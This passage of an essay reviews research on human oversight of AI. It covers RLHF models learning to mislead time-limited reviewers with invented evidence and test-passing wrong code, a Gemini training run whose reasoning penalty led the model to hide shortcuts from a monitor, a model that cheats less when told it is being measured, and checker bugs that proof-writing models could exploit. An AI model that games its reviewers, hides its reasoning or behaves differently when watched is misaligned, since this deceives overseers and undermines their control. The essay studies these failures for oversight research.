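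Bainbridge recognised a version of this problem in 1983. Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then ask a person to check those decisions. If the computer takes more factors into account and works faster than the operator can, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". One remedy was to make the computer use methods and speeds that the operator can follow, even if other methods would work better. For the reactor, that would mean accepting only designs that human engineers can understand, and giving up whatever advantage the other designs might have.

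### The attentive overseer in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on operators staying attentive, which this research calls into question. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act requires people who oversee high-risk AI systems to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, guard against automation bias (a form of over-reliance), and override or disregard the system when necessary.

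These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in June 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the main deadline for high-risk systems in eight listed areas is now 2 December 2027. The remaining high-risk systems have until August 2028. The oversight duties are unchanged. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complains in the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly bought time.

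Mitchell and colleagues criticise such rules for listing what overseers must do with little attention to whether people can realistically do it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm they can't prevent, which creates an illusion of control. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful, and cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. In their account, effective overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Someone whose work is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders doesn't have enough control over their own actions, however conscientious they are.

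Better working conditions could fix that. But the reactor official could have short shifts, regular breaks, training on automation bias and full authority to stop the project, and still not know enough to decide when to stop it.

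## Wrong answers that time-limited reviewers accepted

The aid in the flight simulator gave the same six wrong instructions no matter how often students followed them. But when developers use people's verdicts to train an AI system, training removes the mistakes people catch, so the ones that remain are those people miss.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that human reviewers approved more of the models' answers after RLHF training, although barely any more of the answers were right. Other researchers have since found serious faults in how the models were trained, so parts of the result may depend on those faults.

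Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on language models much as it did on the robot hand. A reward model, like the hand's reward predictor, learns from people's ratings to score answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training therefore raises an estimate of the human verdict $J$, and this estimate may differ from both $J$ and the true value $V$. A language model can exploit flaws in the estimate without fooling people, who notice and reject results such as a barely readable summary that scores well. Wen and colleagues asked whether training also makes a model better at fooling people.

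### Two tasks with an answer key

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit set the answer key.

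In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, of which there were 34 on average.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of arguments about reading passages and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, but a pilot study showed that reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. Training therefore rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This substitute agreed with reviewers' verdicts almost as well as reviewers agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

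| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed in any of the three. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise isn't due to the trained model failing on different questions.

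Unlike the students in the flight simulator, who may have been slacking, the reviewers were trying. The reviewers earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had already dropped applicants who were careless or agreed with everything. Reading reviewers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. Still, the reading reviewers were only slightly more accurate than chance before training, and less accurate than chance after training with the task-specific reward.

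### How the wrong answers changed

The model invented evidence on the reading task both before and after training. Some of the earlier evidence was irrelevant or nonsensical, but after training the invented evidence supported the model's answer. The model also stopped switching from one answer to the other partway through an argument, and it made subtle logical errors instead of crude ones.

After training, wrong programs began to pass the tests that reviewers wrote. In one case, the program written before training failed the reviewer's first test, although it passed 58.3 percent of the official tests. The program written after training passed every test the reviewer tried but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The later programs were also harder to read, which pushed reviewers to rely on their tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers looked for first, such as reading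 past the end of a list.

Those slips had been useful because they often came with deeper errors. Training removed the warning sign and left the error.

Citations offer a similar opportunity. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that only checking can show whether an answer is sourced or just looks sourced, and that developers who collect preferences tend to skip this expensive step.

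Reviewers can accept a model's wrong answers even if the model doesn't intend to mislead them. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

### What an acceptance is worth

Let $q$ be the share of results that are good, $t$ the share of good results that a reviewer accepts, and $f$ the false acceptance rate. The chance that an accepted result is good is

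$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{qt}{qt + (1-q)f}$$

Suppose that 60 of 100 results are good and the reviewer accepts 90 percent of the good ones.

| False acceptance rate | Good results accepted | Bad results accepted | Chance that an accepted result is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54 | 2 | 96% |
| 50% | 54 | 20 | 73% |

At the higher rate, more than a quarter of the accepted results are bad, up from one in 28. Acceptances have also risen from 56 to 74, which would look like progress to anyone without an answer key.

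Harder problems make this worse, even if the reviewer is just as careful. If only 10 of the 100 results are good, an accepted result is 67 percent likely to be good at the lower rate and 17 percent likely at the higher one.

### A rate that training can raise

Suppose an AI system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and can't solve the other 40. On those 40, it can write a clumsy wrong answer, which the reviewer accepts 5 percent of the time, or a polished one, which the reviewer accepts 50 percent of the time. It writes only clumsy ones at first, but training it to get answers accepted leads it to write polished ones instead, and the false acceptance rate rises from 5 to 50 percent. The system still gets 60 questions right, and the reviewer's skill, effort and standards haven't changed.

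In general, the false acceptance rate is a weighted average:

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of bad results that are of kind $k$, and $f_k$ is how often the reviewer accepts that kind. Even if every $f_k$ stays fixed, training can raise $f$ by making the kinds with the highest $f_k$ a larger share of the bad results. An experimenter who tested this reviewer on a fixed set of clumsy answers would measure an acceptance rate of 5 percent, which would be correct for those answers but far too low for the ones the system writes after training. Similarly, an official who catches 95 percent of the flaws that engineers plant in a reactor file may catch far fewer of the flaws left in designs by a system trained on the official's approvals.

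Wen and colleagues also trained models on the answer key. Accuracy then improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than when they trained on the imitation of human verdicts. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and reviewers often answered that they weren't sure. The copilot in the landing game also had the advantage of training on actual outcomes. Its reward depended on where the craft came down, so a crash that looked like a landing would still have been penalized as a crash.

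A high false acceptance rate need not ruin training if the errors are random, like those of the experimenter who sometimes pressed the wrong button. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated that a language model improves as long as the checker accepts a larger share of good results than of bad ones. If the checker accepts 90 percent of good results, raising the false acceptance rate from 5 to 50 percent narrows the gap from 85 percentage points to 40, so training should be slower but still work. Results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) support this for programming. When random false acceptances rose from 5 to 50 percent, the best test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.878, although each figure comes from a single run.

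People's errors aren't random in this way. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stall or wreck its training. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model ended up with 0.6 percent of its answers correct instead of 85.6 percent. When the trick worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it. Another checker accepted 32 percent of a weak model's wrong answers and 83 percent of a stronger model's.

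### Faults in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the most serious objection to Wen and colleagues' result. They found that the code for the reading task cut each passage to a small fraction of its length during training. They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the training examples no longer contained enough text to determine the answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. When they reran the original training, the language model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

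A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by making a wrong answer convincing. In the example above, this would be like moving most of the 60 solvable questions into the group of 40 unsolvable ones.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed around 50 in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the rest of the newer setup, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was a large part of the problem. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

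Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that companies commonly cut long inputs when they can't afford the computing power for full texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long article. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice, and that others had cited it on that understanding.

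The critics are right that the reading experiment reveals little about ordinary RLHF on questions a model can answer, but its faults are more informative about oversight. A reward model that has never seen the passage is much like the reactor official, because both can assess how an argument sounds but not whether it is true. If the official approved safe and dangerous designs equally often, even a system able to design a safe reactor would gain nothing by doing so.

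In the new experiment, Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In their corrected version, 28 percent of the answers were still wrong, and nobody has measured how often reviewers would accept those.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a length limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

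### Hurried reviewers and older models

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, but reviewers had only three minutes. They lacked information more than ability, since similar people with unlimited time had produced the answer key. More time would probably have reduced their errors, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit.

They defend short limits as realistic because much of the feedback companies collect comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each judgement. That is a fair defence for commercial training data, but it is less relevant to an official with months to read a file. The programming task is a closer comparison for that official, because its reviewers had ten minutes, relevant training and a way to run the program. They still accepted almost half of the wrong programs that the model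 wrote after it was trained.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare reviewers of different ability. Stronger reviewers, or reviewers helped by an AI system, might catch more errors. But if their verdicts went back into training, better reviewing might only change which errors survive. The experiment used a single round of training against a fixed reward, so it can't show which would happen.

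The language models were small even for 2024, with 7 billion parameters each, and newer ones may behave better. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

One informal test supports this and shows why such rates are hard to measure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. It cheated in about 10 percent of attempts overall, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model. When peralice skimmed the attempts that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations seemed honest, so peralice at first thought the grader was faulty. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the model's descriptions of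 its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the differences mattered.

peralice describes this work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative. But the reviewer was a specialist looking for cheating, had the code and a grader's warning, and still came close to a false acceptance. On one task, adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. A low cheating rate in a test the model can recognise may therefore not hold elsewhere.

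### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reviewer who can't judge the answer may still notice a plan in the reasoning to score well without doing the task as intended. This works only if such plans keep appearing in the reasoning.

In October 2026, Google described an accident that tested this. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

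During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

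If a monitor flags a shortcut whenever the reasoning mentions one, its false acceptance rate is the share of shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention. That share more than tripled, although the monitor didn't change. Someone who counted only the flags would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Researchers at OpenAI had already produced a similar effect on purpose in *CoT Monitoring*, where they rewarded agents for reasoning that a monitor rated as acceptable. A little of this training helped, but with too much, the agents kept taking shortcuts and stopped revealing them in their reasoning. The researchers suggest that developers may have to avoid training the reasoning directly and accept somewhat worse behaviour so that they can still see it.

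Google likewise avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so that approval does not shape it. This makes the reasoning useful to a reviewer who can recognise a shortcut from a description. The reactor official could spot a sentence about hiding a failed test, but not a sincere mistake about how the coolant behaves.

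## Fact-checkers helped by an AI more accurate than they are

Wen and colleagues could count the wrong programs that reviewers accepted because they had official tests to run on them. Anthropic's proposal to test people on questions that only specialists can answer unaided has the same advantage. It follows a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The expert doesn't help produce the answers and only scores them afterwards, as *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains. The design avoids the main weakness of shared-control studies as evidence about oversight, because its participants can't see whether they succeeded.

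In 2022, Anthropic tested the design with an unreliable language model that is now long out of date. People who talked to the model answered difficult questions better than either they or the model did alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. This suggests a less encouraging reason for the team's success. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model, which can make a team more accurate than either member without anyone judging an argument.

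Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70 percent right whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers those 20 and uses the model's answers for the other 80, they get 20 + 56 = 76 right, six more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95 percent, they get 96 right, one more than the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on subjects most people would know little about: medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions with two options each, and the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of them. Participants guessed first and got 55 percent right. After questioning the model, they got 71 percent right, significantly less than the 75 percent they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

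In 72 cases, a participant chose the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these conversations, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by asking several questions. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

### Sentences the AI was unsure about

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for a part of fact-checking that people still did better than the AI. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users and asked 475 people to research online whether the sentences were accurate. The participants had passed a screening for general competence but were not fact-checkers. Three trained fact-checkers voted on each sentence to produce the answer key.

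The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason from them and give a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", that was the final verdict, with a confidence of 0.61.

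Individual people were right 75.1 percent of the time. Taking a vote among the people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6 percent, still below the AI's 87.7 percent. But the AI did worse than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower.

| Sentences | AI correct | People correct, by vote |
|---|---|---|
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Other 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
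| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The middle row follows from the other two.)

Using people's verdicts on the 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3 percent. This combination showed complementarity, meaning it was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, on a realistic task where the AI was better overall.

The gain of 1.6 points is about 30 sentences. The AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. Nobody checked the other 125 because the AI was more confident about them. Even perfect fact-checkers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5 percent. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

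This is a serious limitation for the reactor official, because an AI system that is confidently wrong about how the coolant behaves would never refer that part of the design to a person.

### Quotations without a verdict

The AI was worse than people on the 280 sentences, so its help could easily have done more harm than good. Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments, each with a different group of about 72 people, and varied how much of the AI's work participants could see.

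| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The other figures imply the 45 percent.)

When the AI's verdicts were right, they raised people's accuracy by about 15 points, and when they were wrong, they lowered it by about 16. The AI was wrong on two in five of these sentences, so most of the gain disappeared. The remaining gain was not statistically significant.

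When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people, while those who saw only the verdict did not. The score never exceeded 62 percent on these sentences, which should have made people cautious. Perhaps any supporting detail, even a low score, makes a verdict look more considered.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of over-reliance. The display warned people that the AI's verdict could be wrong, and in a separate test, offering a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80 percent right did not reduce over-reliance.

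The quotations came word for word from websites, so they could be accurate and useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues give the example of strawberries as a source of vitamin C. One quotation gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 milligrams, and another gives the content of 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 milligrams. Anyone can compare the two numbers without relying on the AI's judgement.

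Quotations work here because the raters had mostly an information gap. Finding the right page was hard, but understanding it was not.

### When practice replaced the help

The best result in the study, 91.3 percent, came from combining the AI's confident verdicts with votes by people who saw the quotations. On the 280 uncertain sentences, these people were right 84.5 percent of the time. But to collect enough votes, Jain and colleagues had opened this round to everyone from the earlier rounds, so many participants may have had practice.

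Results from a later round suggest that practice mattered a good deal. Unaided individuals judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent. Combining people's votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3 percent accuracy when people had no help and 90.5 percent when they saw the quotations, a negligible difference. Neither figure is directly comparable with the earlier 91.3 percent, because there were fewer votes per sentence in this round. Seeing everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, now reduced individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent.

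This is probably because practised people find the useful pages themselves, so the quotations save them work without changing their answers. A wrong verdict can still mislead them, and because they are right more often, it is more likely to replace a correct judgement. A company that tested its display on beginners and kept using it for a year could therefore make its own staff less accurate.

### Smaller gains on other tasks

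Fact-checking may have been an unusually favourable case. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long reading passages and conversations that might involve deception. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them. The researchers dropped one source on which the AI was almost perfect and used some of the remaining questions to tune their method, which left 952 for the final test.

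The AI got 68.9 percent of these right, people got 49.9 percent by vote, and the best combination got 69.3 percent. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was far too small to establish an effect of this size.

People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Someone who always knew which to believe could have reached 77.8 percent accuracy, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. On the deception tasks, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

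Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the work. The AI split each question into about nine subtasks, and people answered the ones where its confidence was lowest. On the questions where the AI had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points for long reading passages and lowered it by almost 42 points for graduate-level science.

Splitting the task into subtasks made no difference for deception, although this result rests on only about 30 items. The AI had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the AI in that conversation was behaving suspiciously. When the conversation contained gardening advice, for example, the subtasks were all about gardening. Splitting a reactor file into a thousand simple questions could fail in the same way, because the official might answer every question correctly even if none of them was about the fault.

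*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study by a team that included several of the same researchers. The team collected judgements on 3,957 items from tasks related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of items, people were right and Claude was wrong. The researchers had chosen tasks on which AI accuracy was below 70 percent, so these results don't mean that people are catching up.

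The study's most worrying finding is that people were less accurate with an AI's help on the items that the AI got wrong by itself. In one version, Claude suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores, a format meant to discourage people from deferring to it. On Claude's mistakes, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with it. In the other version, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts, and accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. As in the flight simulator, the total didn't show this harm. Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on the items that the AI got right.

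When Claude's top-ranked suggestion was wrong but another was right, only 11 percent of people who chose a suggestion picked the right one in a test of detecting lies, and 16 percent in a test of understanding conversations. They would have done better by picking at random. They couldn't see the ranking, so the wrong answer itself must have looked more convincing.

People who had help also approved unsafe detailed plans more often. The false acceptance rate was 10.3 percent without help, 18.8 percent with suggested answers and 15.1 percent with divided tasks. Shi and colleagues caution that comparisons between these groups don't prove that the help caused the difference.

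They also tested many rules for choosing between a person's answer and the AI's. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and AI partner, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

### What a person adds

Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, and let $q$ be the share of its mistakes on which a person is right. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the most that the person can add is

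$$\Omega = (1-a)\,q$$

For Claude in the study by Shi and colleagues, this is 0.347 × 0.367, or 12.7 percentage points. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95 percent and $q$ stayed the same, the person could add at most 1.8 points. Wrongly overruling 2 percent of the AI's correct answers would lose 1.9 points and cancel the gain. $q$ might well fall, since the remaining mistakes could be ones that people also find hard.

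A drone pilot, by contrast, contributes more as the copilot improves. Suppose the target is one of four objects, and only the pilot knows which. A clumsy copilot that completes 40 percent of its flights will face the right object 10 percent of the time if it guesses and 40 percent of the time if the pilot chooses, so the pilot adds 30 percentage points. With a copilot that flies perfectly, the pilot's choice raises the success rate from 25 to 100 percent, adding 75 points. The pilot's contribution grows because better flying makes the copilot more likely to reach the chosen object but doesn't help it identify the target.

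The fact-checker, by contrast, contributes only where the AI is wrong, and developers are working to make that happen less often.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments fits this account. According to Recchia and colleagues, it found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform the better of the two when the person was more accurate than the AI or the task was creating content. They tended to do worse when the AI was more accurate or the task was making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and those from the last two years of that period showed no overall effect, so the average loss may not be a good guide to current systems.

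### Values and independence

There is a good argument that people will always have something to contribute. Jain and colleagues point out that people are, by definition, more accurate than an AI on questions about human preferences. Values also change over time, and an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. On these questions, an overseer is in much the same position as the drone pilot.

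This seems right for part of the official's job. If two reactors are equally safe, but one is cheaper and the other spares a village, engineering knowledge can't settle which to build. But most judgements about values also depend on facts, such as which designs keep the risk of an accident below what the public will accept. The experiments don't show how much people's knowledge of values adds, because they use questions with a reliable answer key, and those are mostly questions of fact.

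A second argument for keeping a less accurate person involved is that, as Jain and colleagues note, a future AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and the person could then serve as an independent check. The October study offers some support for this. People's mistakes correlated less with an AI's (0.41) than two AI models' mistakes did with each other (0.60). But people lost some of this independence when an AI helped them. An official who relied on the AI system's summary of the reactor file might therefore sign off without adding an independent judgment.

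### Debate

Both arguments would be stronger if help made people better at catching an AI's mistakes. In debate, one of the two AI systems has an incentive to point out those mistakes. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study became more accurate after reading a debate. Groups of judges, whose answers were combined by weighted voting, did better still, rising from 45.8 percent accuracy before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

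Discussion among judges was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. When AI models judged the debates, one improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but most showed no comparable gain.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, one AI proposed a program or a puzzle solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge gave the verdict. Adding the critic cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two.

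Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail. The judge can then work through that one case, which is much easier than assessing the whole program. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

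The reactor official could easily find a critic who is better at judging reactors, but would find it harder to check the critic's claims. If the critic says a pipe will crack at a certain temperature and the designer says it won't, the official needs either a test of the pipe or someone who understands metal fatigue.

None of these experiments trained a system on the judge's verdicts. Such training raised false acceptances among the reviewers that Wen and colleagues studied. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems to produce solutions that a weaker AI judge would accept. Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions while the share of correct ones eventually fell. When they also trained the model to criticise solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

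Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the answer key. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms. In early trials it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and they think that fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. They could see the problem because they had the correct answers. A word limit could also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated fault, such as one in a reactor, which may well take more than 150 words.

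### A widening gap

In most of these experiments, the AI is only somewhat better than its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows, using four games between AI systems of different abilities. They measured general ability on chess's Elo scale, where a side rated 400 points higher should win about ten out of eleven direct comparisons.

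| Game | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Identifying a hidden culprit in a party game | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who flipped a coin would be right 50 percent of the time, so debate's large lead over the rest overstates how well it works. The success rates fall further as the gap widens.

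These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps works 80 percent of the time, all three will work only 51 percent of the time.

The figures come from lines fitted to results from simplified games played only by AIs, so they don't predict how often people would fail. But they are a reason not to assume that an oversight method will keep working once the system becomes even more capable than its overseer.

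### Who writes the answer key

All of these studies needed a source of correct answers. Jain and colleagues used trained fact-checkers, and Elasky and colleagues used hidden tests and puzzle solutions. Shi and colleagues considered more than 40 sets of questions and kept eight. They required each answer key to be at least 90 percent correct, which is reasonable when the AI is right about two thirds of the time.

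The answer key would be a poor standard for judging a much better AI. Suppose the key is wrong on five of 100 questions, and the AI is wrong on two others. The AI will lose marks on seven questions, although it answered five of them correctly. A person who makes the same five mistakes as the key will appear to have corrected the AI five times, and the researchers will report complementarity where there was none.

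Jain and colleagues expect such research to become harder as AI improves, because answers that are clearly better than the AI's own will be harder to collect. They add that some areas, such as moral reasoning, may already lack reliable answers. A sandwiching experiment with the reactor official would be possible today, but only with designs that engineers understand well enough to score.

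## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

In mathematics, a computer program can check whether a proof is correct, even when no specialist had managed to find the result. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs by AI models that settled questions mathematicians had worked on for decades. Many of these proofs are easier to judge than the simulated robot hand's grasp, although the hand had only learned where to position itself in front of a camera. A more capable system's results are therefore not always harder to judge.

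### How a proof checker works

No mathematician can personally check every result they rely on, a long-standing problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". The proof checker Lean reduces the need for such checking. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct. Mathematicians later adopted it.

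Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small example from de Moura is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The code first defines a number $n$ as odd if there is a whole number $k$ with $n = 2k + 1$. It then states the theorem: if $n$ is odd, so is $n \times n$. The proof has to produce a suitable whole number for the square, and $2k^2 + 2k$ works, because

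$$(2k+1)^2 = 4k^2 + 4k + 1 = 2(2k^2 + 2k) + 1$$

For $n = 7$, $k$ is 3 and the new number is 24, and 49 is 2 × 24 + 1. If the author had written $2k^2 + k$ instead, the two sides would not match and Lean would reject the proof at that line. It would do so whether the author was a student, a professor or an AI system, and however convincing the surrounding text was.

The program that accepts or rejects the steps is called the kernel. A Lean user may use large and complicated tools to find a proof, but whatever they produce must go through the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as a small trusted component. The two obvious ways to cheat are to write "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof, and to add a convenient new axiom. Both leave a trace that anyone can look for.

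A person can use computer proof checking without being able to find the proof or even follow it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified it with only minor corrections, although they did not fully understand it. A similar tool would help the reactor official, who does not have one.

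### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is itself a program, and AI systems have become very good at finding bugs in programs. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, July 2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a kernel bug and also passed a second, independent checker.

Lean's developers fixed the official kernel and now ship four others with it, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still affect it, so Breitner used AI to translate it into a second programming language. Such a bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

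Nobody has to trust Claude's account of con-leche, because a kernel that Claude did not write checked the consistency proof. This addresses the apparent circularity of an AI system writing the program that checks the work of AI systems. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people could check it with con-leche alongside the other checkers.

Breitner also considers whether AI agents might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof they were asked for, and has not yet seen one do so unless someone explicitly told it to. The possibility matters because a model trained to produce proofs that a kernel accepts would be rewarded for exploiting any bug it found. A bug in a kernel, unlike a human reviewer's blind spot, stays fixed once someone fixes it.

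### The results of autumn 2026

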